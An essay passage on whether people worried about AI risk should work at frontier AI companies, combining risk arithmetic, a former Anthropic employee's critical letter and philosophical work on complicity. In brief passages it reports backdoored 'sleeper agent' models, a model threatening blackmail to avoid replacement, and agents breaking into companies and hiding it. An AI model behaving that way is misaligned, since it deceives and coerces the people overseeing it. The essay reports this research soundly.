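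Even 53 minutes could matter. Suppose that moving the whole industry forward by a year adds 2 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone, and that a fifth of any one company's gain in speed carries over to the industry. Her 53 minutes would then raise that chance by 0.4 in a million, which is about 3,300 expected deaths among 8.2 billion people for each year she stays. The inputs are invented, but they show why having a tiny effect is a poor reason to ignore the question when the stakes are this large.

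Delay can also do harm. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 31 million more deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a rise of 0.38 percentage points in the risk of extinction. An engineer who thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk by less than that should want her company to go faster. Being hard to replace makes her effect larger, whether that effect is good or bad, so for her it is a reason to stay.

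### A safety researcher's replacement

For a safety researcher, the calculation needs two more terms. Let *s* be the amount by which her research lowers the risk, *a* the amount by which her work speeds up the company, and *s*′ and *a*′ the same amounts for her replacement. Let *k* be the risk added by one year of extra speed, and *n* the reduction in risk from her next job, beyond what someone else would have achieved in it. If she leaves, the risk changes by

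(*s* − *s*′) − *k*(*a* − *a*′) − *n*.

On the figures above, *k* is 4,000 in a million. Suppose her research lowers the risk by 10 in a million each year, while a replacement who cares less about safety would choose more commercial problems and lower it by 6. She speeds up the company by 0.05%, because safer models are easier to sell, and he would speed it up by 0.06%. If she left, the risk would rise by 4 in a million because of the change in research and by 0.4 in a million because of the extra speed. The total is 4.4 in a million, so she should stay. This increase is eleven times as large as the reduction in risk from the engineer's departure.

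| Who leaves, and what differs | Change in risk, per million |
|---|---|
| Engineer, as above | −0.4 |
| Engineer, post empty for three months (first year) | −1.3 |
| Engineer joins a rival that would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good | 0 |
| Engineer joins a rival that creates a new post for her | +3.6 |
| Safety researcher, as above | +4.4 |
| Safety researcher, with an equally committed replacement | 0 |
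| Safety researcher takes an outside job where she lowers the risk by 5 more than anyone else would | −0.6 |
| Safety researcher whose company ignores her findings but uses her methods in its products (*s* = 1, *s*′ = 0.6, *a* = 0.1%, *a*′ = 0.06%) | −1.2 |

How much the engineer changes by leaving depends mainly on where she goes next. Alberto, the commentator in *The Singularity Paradox*, points out that news coverage favours people who move between AI companies, such as Andrej Karpathy, who went from OpenAI to Anthropic. A capabilities researcher who makes that kind of move may not slow anyone down.

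The safety researcher's answer depends mainly on whether the company uses what she finds and who would replace her. She can investigate both by asking which launches changed because of her team's results and looking at who the company hired the last time someone left. Nearly everything also depends on the 10 in a million figure, which is much harder to check.

### Why some of the most worried people stay

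The calculation leaves out an employee's influence on the company's decisions. A month is about 830 times as long as 53 minutes, so if the engineer has more than a one in 830 chance each year of persuading her company to slow its research by a month, and would lose that chance by leaving, she reduces the risk more by staying. This is probably the best argument for staying in a capabilities job. It is also easy to abuse, because almost anyone can believe she has a one in 830 chance, and nothing in a single year will prove her wrong.

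Evan Hubinger is the clearest example of an employee who shares the alarm and stays. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Nolan reports that he also said Anthropic isn't clearly on track to find a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Alberto also counts Jakub Pachocki and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI among the insiders whose views are close to Jacob Coxon's.

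A developer can give a safety researcher access to large models and the computing power to retrain them. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024, then put the models through standard safety training. The hidden behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models. An outsider without those resources would have struggled to discover this.

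Some safety research doesn't need this access. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 test of whether the company's pre-launch audits could catch models trained to sabotage it, which is work for insiders. It also lists a February 2026 essay on why AI assistants might behave like humans, which a philosopher could have written at a university. A safety researcher who says she needs to stay for the access should be able to name experiments she couldn't run elsewhere.

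Insiders can also provide evidence that outsiders find hard to dismiss. In 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which a model working as an email agent at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The researchers ran similar tests on other companies' models, so outsiders could have done much the same. But a developer's warning about its own product probably attracts more attention than a critic's.

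Many insiders also fear that if they leave, only the unworried will remain. Suppose half of a 40-person team is worried, ten worried members leave, and one in five of their replacements is worried. The worried share falls from 50% to 30%. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024. Transformer counted ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, credited on OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of safety grants. Only three were still at the company by the following May. But OpenAI still employed outspoken safety researchers in 2026, including the three it dismissed in October, so departures don't necessarily leave a company permanently without people who speak up.

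Others have joined while aware of the danger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had spent years studying the stakes at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. He described his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Ignorance of the evidence probably doesn't explain why people like him join, but they could still be wrong about where they can help.

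### How staying can do harm

A respected safety researcher makes her employer look more responsible, whether or not it listens to her. Politicians may trust its assurances more, and idealistic graduates may apply. If she has no influence on its decisions, lending it this credibility could be her largest effect, and it would be negative. She can reduce the harm by saying publicly that the company has no adequate plan, as Hubinger did, but she has to keep saying it.

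Safety work can also speed up the race. Researchers who worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT far more useful than the raw model, and ChatGPT's success drew rivals into the race. The method also made models better behaved, so it isn't obvious whether the researchers did more harm than good. But few of them would have counted a worldwide investment boom among the likely effects of their work.

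People also change to fit the place where they work. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in early 2026. His resignation letter, covered in Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, described constant pressure, both in himself and in the organisation, to set aside what mattered most. After two years, an employee who joined a company to change it may have come to regard its compromises as normal, and she would have trouble noticing this herself.

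These objections are much stronger for some jobs than for others. According to 80,000 Hours' *Bonus*, a compilation of its podcast interviews, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz opposes working at AI companies except in some safety roles. The calculations above fit that view fairly well. They also suggest that some safety roles don't justify working at an AI company, because a safety researcher whose findings never change anything may mainly be helping to sell the product.

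### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is the most detailed recent argument that staying can do harm. Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, questions whether the company has made the world better. He joined in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He quit about three months before publishing the letter in late November, and updated it on 1 December. He left partly because he was no longer confident that "the world was better off because Anthropic existed", and hundreds of conversations with outsiders then strengthened his doubts.

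Zarkesh thinks Anthropic began with a sincere belief that the people building powerful AI should understand its risks and make real sacrifices to avoid them. He also believes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares immensely about the world. But he thinks the company's founding belief also makes it easier to compromise on safety, because if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, altruists have a strong reason to keep it ahead. He was disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

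He traces this through the company's history. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to favour progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He says competition also weakened its safety policies. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. It also reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", under which it keeps no record of a business customer's exchanges with its models. He presumably counts this as a retreat on safety because records can help a company spot misuse.

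Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its public warnings. He also lists recent sacrifices it made without waiting for rivals: it embedded outside evaluators, delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety work. He still finds its net impact hard to defend. He argues that Anthropic accelerated the AI race by advancing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers models to distill (training their own models on another model's answers), and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI.

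Zarkesh is even more worried about what he calls Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and China, which he thinks have hindered cooperation. The company justifies its own speed by distrusting others, so it has an incentive to keep distrusting them. Its employees do too, because people who have built their identities around doing good will find it painful to learn that their work may have done harm. Zarkesh says he didn't recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until after he left.

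His remedy is trust between the companies. OpenAI had just published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text, which companies could use to agree how fast to go. He calls this "a true olive branch", because companies guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate. He admits that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it, and that perplexity only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, since later training and safety filters also affect what it does. But every alternative has flaws, and he fears that Anthropic could always find a respectable reason to reject a deal that would make it lose its position.

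According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh thinks setting a good example has little effect on rivals who don't trust the company setting it. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Zarkesh also wants Amodei and Sam Altman to talk directly instead of through essays and posts. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

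The company argues that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, so it is better to have careful developers at the front than careless ones. A developer at the front can test safety methods on the strongest models, show that customers will accept safeguards, and speak to governments with authority. The steps Zarkesh praises are partly evidence for this, since only a company that trains frontier models can delay a frontier training run. In *AI #197*, Zvi reports that Amodei followed his September call for slower progress with a second essay, which set out five things AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic had already taken towards them.

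Zarkesh's letter is strong evidence of how Anthropic's reasoning looks from inside, but weaker evidence about the company's net effect on the world, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Without Anthropic, Chinese developers could have distilled OpenAI's models instead, and OpenAI and Google would still have had strong commercial reasons to race each other. But Zarkesh identifies a specific way sincere people could go wrong, so Anthropic can't answer him by pointing out that its people are sincere.

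His doubt about the company also doesn't mean that any one employee should leave. Even if the world would be better without Anthropic, one resignation would leave the company running with one fewer person who might agree with him. If he is right that the company now needs to question its own beliefs, it needs employees who are willing to do that.

### When another strong competitor adds to the danger

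Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this dispute in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winning team's AI turns out well equals that team's safety level. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

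Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and A leads B by a gap of *g*. If A chooses safety *s*, B can win only by choosing less than *s* − *g*. B therefore gets up to *s* − *g* by undercutting A, and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting A win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. B does better by undercutting if *s* is greater than *g* ÷ *e*, so A must keep its safety at or below that level to win. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *g* ÷ *e*, or zero if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

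Now let A have a capability of 1.0 and B 0.4, and let a third company, C, join them.

| C's capability | Leader's gap | Disaster if *e* = 1 | Disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No C | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

With full enmity, C raises the risk if its capability is between 0.4 and 1.6. A weak newcomer changes nothing, and one too far ahead to catch makes the race safer. Anthropic became a close competitor, which is the kind of newcomer that raises the risk. The table also supports Zarkesh's concern about distrust. With C at 0.7, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 brings the risk back down to 40%, its level before C joined.

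A careful C needn't add to the danger. Suppose C is at 0.7 but has an enmity of only 0.3, because it mainly wants somebody to win safely. It would undercut A only if A chose more safety than 0.3 ÷ 0.3, or 1, which is impossible. B is still the only company limiting how much safety A chooses, so the risk stays at 40%. But this works only if C is really willing to lose and A knows it. A company that rarely accepts any decision that might put it behind doesn't meet the first condition.

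In the row where C leads with 1.2, C has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, because A, which is more hostile, would undercut anything higher. If C refused to cut safety at all, A would win with a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall from 80% to 40%.

Anthropic could reply that the model leaves out its main contribution, which is to reduce how much speed every developer gives up for safety. If research halves the speed lost for each unit of safety, the leader can have twice as much safety for the same loss of speed. With C at 0.7 and full enmity, that would just cancel the danger C adds. With C at 1.2, Anthropic's research would have to cut the speed lost per unit of safety to a third to do the same. Anthropic's case depends on whether its research has achieved anything like this, and nobody has a good measurement.

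Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the risk tends to rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This seems to conflict with Zarkesh's praise for OpenAI's disclosure, but he values the figures because companies could use them to check whether an agreement is being kept, and the teams in the model can't make agreements. Without an agreement, publishing the figures might just help a close rival judge how much risk to take to win.

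### Changes that followed objections

The case for staying depends on insiders sometimes changing what a company does. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a good example. In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because it hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. Employees at AI companies had urged executives to pause that September.

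The reported reason for cancelling the release was the test result, though, and no public account establishes that a protest changed the decision. OpenAI's leaders also had other grounds for caution. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents had spent the summer breaking into other companies and trying to hide what they had done. The case is better evidence for the value of people who do careful testing than for the value of dissent. The effect was also limited, since Zvi was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model by early December, so a successor arrived within about two months of the cancelled release.

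In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company. Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they would delay releasing a model that didn't meet their safety bar. If a team leader sometimes struggled to get resources the company had publicly promised, a junior researcher should be modest in estimating her own influence.

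The effect of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 is harder to assess. Tomek Korbak said he had raised concerns about monitoring for months, according to the Indian Express. After the three published their letter, OpenAI accepted its points on monitoring and outside evaluators in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. But Altman had already promised outside evaluators more access on 12 September, nearly four weeks before the letter, so the letter can't have caused that promise, though it may have made it harder to break.

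| What changed | What staff had done | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it (2024) | Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Vox obtained the papers | Press coverage, which depended on what former staff revealed |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Ran the tests; some employees at AI companies urged a pause | The test results and the summer's break-ins |
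| OpenAI restated its commitment to outside evaluators (2026) | Published a letter after the dismissals | Altman's earlier promise, and Anthropic's example |
| Anthropic delayed a training run and moved researchers to safety (2026) | Two team leaders publicly endorsed Coxon's warning | Its own models' unauthorised actions during tests |
| Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of its draft federal law (2026) | Nothing on record | Public criticism |

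The order of events in each row is documented, but the claim that staff influenced the outcome is mostly an inference. That inference is strongest for OpenAI's exit papers, because the company changed its position within days of the reports and had no other obvious reason to do so. This was also a small concession for OpenAI compared with delaying a frontier model. Employees seem to have had more success changing contracts, policies and political positions than changing decisions about what to train, which are the source of the danger they fear.

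Wiblin is more optimistic, calling the record of holding AI companies to account "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" involved. He attributes this partly to many people in the companies wanting to do the right thing. But he credits staff, journalists, outside experts and advocates together, so an employee can't infer from his claim how much staff achieved. He also credits people who quit and speak out, so his view is compatible with leaving.

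Wiblin's own example of Anthropic's draft law shows that a success can be partial. Under the draft, only the US Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would expire after 45 days. After heavy criticism, Anthropic offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches but, by Wiblin's account, not to let them stop a model's training or use. He urged employees to keep up the pressure, which is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that their pressure produced the first concession.

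Public cases are a biased sample. A manager who quietly drops a risky experiment after a researcher objects won't announce it, and nobody writes about the objections that failed. An employee can therefore judge her own influence better than an outsider can, provided she records her objections and their results. Before each objection, she could write down how likely she thinks it is to change the decision. If she usually says 10%, she should expect two changes in 20 attempts. If her estimates were right, 20 failures in a row would happen only 12% of the time, and 30 only 4%. After 30 failures, she should stop counting her influence as a reason to stay.

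## Judging whether it is right to take part

Suppose 30 of Ruth's objections have failed, and the company could replace her within days with an equally good engineer. If she left, almost nothing would change. She may still feel that she shouldn't be the one doing this work, but that feeling alone doesn't show that the work is wrong.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known case of this kind in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. In the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, the older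 man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the job will still exist if George refuses. In Williams's version, it would then go to a man with no scruples, who would advance the research faster.

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their effects, would tell George to accept the job, because the research would go more slowly and his children would be better off. An AI researcher who says "better me than somebody who doesn't care" makes the same argument.

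Williams accepted these predictions but, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains, rejected "negative responsibility", the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If that idea is right, the rival's enthusiasm for weapons gives George a reason to make them himself. Williams thought George's opposition to weapons was one of the commitments that made him who he was. He argued that a theory that requires George to drop it whenever other people's plans make this efficient attacks his integrity, in the sense of acting from his own convictions.

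Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other case, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot 20 prisoners, and their captain offers to free 19 if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, but he objected to a theory that made the choice look obvious. He was more doubtful that George should take the job. An AI employee's position is closer to George's, since no identifiable person will die immediately if she refuses.

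Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, argued the opposite in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). If George refuses, he keeps his hands clean, but the victims of the faster research suffer for it. Glover compares this attitude to that of an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

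Williams replied that George's reluctance expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, and isn't just an unpleasant sensation to weigh against other people's suffering. Calling it self-indulgent assumes that the judgement is mistaken. But Glover points out that some strong moral feelings don't survive reflection. An atheist brought up to attend church may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and he is right to ignore the guilt.

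In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976), Williams separated concern for other people from concern for oneself as the sort of person who cares about them. An engineer who refuses to train a model because it might harm people is concerned for them. If she mainly wants to be able to say she had no part in it, Glover's charge is fair. The same charge can apply to someone who stays because she likes to think of herself as the conscience of a reckless company.

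Integrity is a good reason to respect George's refusal, but it doesn't adequately explain why the work would be wrong. A chemist with no objection to weapons could take the job without acting against his convictions. If the job is wrong for that chemist too, the reason must be what he would be taking part in.

### Accountability for a joint project

Christopher Kutz, an American legal philosopher, tried to explain this in *Complicity* (2000). His main example, as Levine describes it in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 men flew in 1,000 planes, and the attack killed roughly 35,000 civilians, though a commission of historians later concluded that it killed at most 25,000. Just as many people would have died with 999 planes, so each crew member could truthfully say he made no difference.

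Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". Levine doesn't think this makes each airman guilty of homicide. But an airman should feel regret and examine his own conduct, and there would be something wrong with him if he said he didn't care because the number of dead would have been the same without him.

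The principle applies only when people work together on purpose. Employees of an AI company share a plan, unlike drivers who make a motorway dangerous by all speeding on it. Levine also thinks that someone who buys shares in a company whose negligence kills people has made that his moral problem. If so, an engineer who resigns but keeps $3.6 million of vested shares hasn't entirely stopped taking part.

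The legal philosopher John Gardner disagreed, arguing in *Complicity and causality* that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making a difference to it. This matters less for AI employees than for the airmen, because an engineer usually makes some difference, even if it is only 53 minutes of progress a year. But if he is right, her share of the responsibility depends on that contribution.

Kutz's principle doesn't imply that Ruth should resign, either. It assumes that the joint project is wrong, and insiders describe the same project differently. One may say that the company is learning to control a dangerous technology, and another that it is trying to build the strongest model before OpenAI does. The second description is probably more accurate if the company trains the next model whether or not it has learned to control the last one. Even then, a safety researcher might take part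 to make the project less harmful, and Kutz's principle alone doesn't distinguish her from an engineer who wants to win.

### Three employees compared

The philosophers Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin distinguish degrees of involvement in a wrong. Their book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013), deals largely with dilemmas in humanitarian aid. They define complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are "co-principals", and each bears full responsibility for it (Lepora and Goodin, 2017).

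According to a summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a contributor's blame is

(*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *P*).

*B* is how bad the main wrong is. *R* is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether she acts voluntarily, knows she is contributing to the wrong, and knows it is wrong. *C* is the size of her contribution, including how essential it is, how close it is to the harm, and whether she could reverse it. *P* is how much she shares the wrongdoers' purpose.

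In this example, the wrong is that a company's leaders train a more powerful model without an adequate way to control it. The table applies the formula to three people, using invented scores from 0 to 1 and a badness of 0.8.

| | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining engineer** who wants to beat rivals | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| **Safety researcher** whose monitoring software also helps sales | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
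| **Recruiter** who believes in the company but knows little about the risks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The recruiter doesn't work on the models, and her candidates decide for themselves whether to join. Most of her score comes from her enthusiasm. If she reads the warnings of the company's own researchers and continues as before, her responsibility might rise to 0.9 and her blame to 0.59. She can't avoid this by refusing to read them, because the account also applies to people who should have known what they were contributing to.

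The safety researcher's score depends on how much the company needs her work. If hospitals won't buy the model without her software, and their money pays for the next training run, her contribution might be 0.6. Her blame would then be 0.52, compared with 0.36 for an engineer who dislikes the race and shares none of its aims, so job titles are a poor guide to complicity.

The engineer's score may be too low, because if the wrong is the training itself, she carries it out rather than only contributing to it. The summary makes a similar distinction, treating consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime as co-principals, unlike a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm. A pretraining engineer who helps plan the run seems closer to the consultants, while one who fixes a faulty data file at a manager's request seems closer to the researcher.

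The formula also oddly leaves how bad the wrong is out of its second half, so someone who eagerly shares the purpose of a petty wrong gets as much blame from that half as someone who eagerly shares the purpose of a terrible one. The formula is more useful as a list of questions than as a measure of blame.

Blame also doesn't settle what someone should do. Lepora and Goodin think it can be right to contribute to a wrong if that is the only way to achieve a greater good, such as feeding starving people in an area where a warlord takes some of the food, but they insist that the lesser evil is still an evil. On this view, the safety researcher may be right to stay, but she shouldn't pretend that her good intentions mean she isn't contributing to the project. She could, for example, tell customers plainly what her software can't catch.

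### "Someone else would do it"

Glover's essay starts with a scientist who develops chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that somebody else would do it if he didn't. A hired killer or a police torturer could usually say the same, Glover notes, so the excuse must have limits.

Glover first deals with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later, they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) records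 a student's doubt that this is enough, since one person's share of something like city air pollution may be too small to make an act wrong. That doubt has less force when the total harm is the death of everyone.

But divisibility doesn't answer the chemist's argument that someone else would do the job. If another bandit will take any bean the first one leaves, the villagers go hungry either way. Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must include all the relevant facts. One of those facts is that an equally able person would take the job if the chemist refused it. If everyone in the chemist's position took such a job, the same research would get done as if they had all refused.

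Glover therefore looks at side effects. A chemist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, while the applicant who replaces him might not have done anything useful otherwise. If he refuses on principle, he may make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects can reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Refusals might spread through AI research in the same way, though nobody can say how many refusals would be needed to start this.

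Glover also considers a chemist who takes the job and deliberately works slowly. The chemist would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. An AI researcher who stays to secretly slow a project down faces the same danger. Glover admits that side effects sometimes favour taking the job, particularly for someone with little influence, a large family and no other prospects, which is close to George's situation.

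The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit objected to dividing up responsibility at all. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984), he rejects the "share-of-the-total" view and instead compares what happens if someone acts with what happens if she doesn't. In his example, four people standing on a platform can save 100 trapped miners. I could be one of the four, or I could save ten other people elsewhere by myself, in which case someone else would take my place on the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, I should stand on the platform, because my share would be 25 miners, which is more than ten. But only 100 people survive if I do that, and 110 survive if I go elsewhere.

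So being replaceable does matter, for good work as much as for bad. If an employee says that her capabilities work does no harm because someone else would do it, she can't also take full credit for safety work that someone else would do. If an equally committed researcher would take over Ruth's testing job, she should ask whether there is useful work that nobody else would do.

Parfit thought this method misses some wrongs. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, though together they killed him. Parfit concluded in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Staff at two AI companies are in a similar position if either company would create the same danger without the other. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the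 Worth of Mere Participation*, Petersson (2004) warns against reading Parfit's conclusion as a claim that merely taking part is wrong.

Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In his draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. On this view, each employee need only consider the expected effects of her own choice, which are rarely exactly zero.

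Parfit also worried about harms and benefits too small for anyone to perceive, such as when a thousand soldiers each add a little water to a supply shared by a thousand wounded men. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment handles such effects better than Parfit's approach. It also suits AI better, because an engineer slightly changes the probability of a harm that everyone would notice, rather than causing billions of harms too small to notice.

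If someone else would do Ruth's work, her resignation makes nobody safer. But she may still have something better to do, and being replaceable doesn't justify her endangering the people at risk. They could fairly make the same objection to her replacement.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, faced this choice during the Second World War. In early 1944 he came to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes an article in which Rotblat recalled convincing himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He never imagined that the Allies should use it themselves.

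In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says this felt like a betrayal. The physicist Niels Bohr also told him he feared a nuclear arms race. Rotblat still stayed for several more months. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said he had doubted from the beginning that his presence was justified, but couldn't rule out that Germany would find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave.

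Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany. He says the most common reason they gave for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others wanted to put off the debate until the war with Japan was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

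The authorities didn't make it easy for him to leave. Security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and give away the bomb's secrets. He could refute the accusation, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, even though his superior had approved the meetings. The officers made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

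The comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI holds in some ways. "We must build it before somebody worse does" is also the main argument at frontier AI developers, and it is hard to drop after years of acting on it. Curiosity, loyalty and career worries can remain after the original reason is gone. Scientists who planned to debate the bomb after the first test had only about three weeks before Hiroshima. An AI employee who waits for one more result similarly risks deciding too late.

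But Rotblat lost his reason for staying when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Nobody at Anthropic can say that OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers have given up. Even if they keep going, the reason for racing could fail if having a careful company in the lead turned out to make the others faster and no safer.

The dangers also differ. A country might deter a nuclear attack by having its own bomb. If the danger is that a company loses control of its model, a second company with a model it can't control doesn't deter anything. The wartime argument for matching a rival is therefore weaker for AI, unless the leading company finds safer methods and others adopt them. On the other hand, AI may bring large benefits in peacetime, and some AI employees work mainly on preventing the disaster, which gives them a reason to stay that Rotblat didn't have.

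His case also doesn't show that leaving works. The project continued, and because he kept quiet, his departure could hardly persuade his colleagues. His influence came later, from decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Forty years after leaving, he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### A risk nobody agreed to

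People who might die in an AI catastrophe have little say in how companies train models, just as the bomb's victims had no say in its development. This lack of consent can't by itself make the work wrong, because everyone who drives also puts strangers at some risk without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that we may expose a person to risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people benefit from roads and the law limits how dangerously anyone may drive.

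Frontier AI fits that description badly at present. The owners and staff receive much of the early benefit, while the risk of extinction falls on everybody, including people who never use the products. The risk is also far greater than regulators normally accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 1% a year. He may be much too pessimistic, but his estimate would have to be about a hundred times too high for the industry to meet that standard.

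An engineer could reply that her own contribution is tiny. In the earlier example, each year she stayed raised everyone's risk of death by 0.4 in a million, and the same regulator considers one in a million broadly acceptable. But if 2,500 engineers each added that much, the total would be one in 1,000, ten times the regulator's limit of one in 10,000. Like the bandits, each could claim to have taken almost nothing from anyone. A limit designed for a whole industry can't be used to decide how much risk each worker may add.

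She couldn't pay people to accept the risk, either. American regulators value small reductions in the risk of death at roughly $10 million or more per life saved. At that rate, a risk of 0.4 in a million is worth about $4 per person, or $33 billion for the whole world. Even at a thousandth of that rate, she would owe $33 million a year, but by month 12 in the worked grant she has earned only $3.6 million of shares. Her high pay reflects what her work is worth to the company and its investors, who don't have to compensate the people it endangers.

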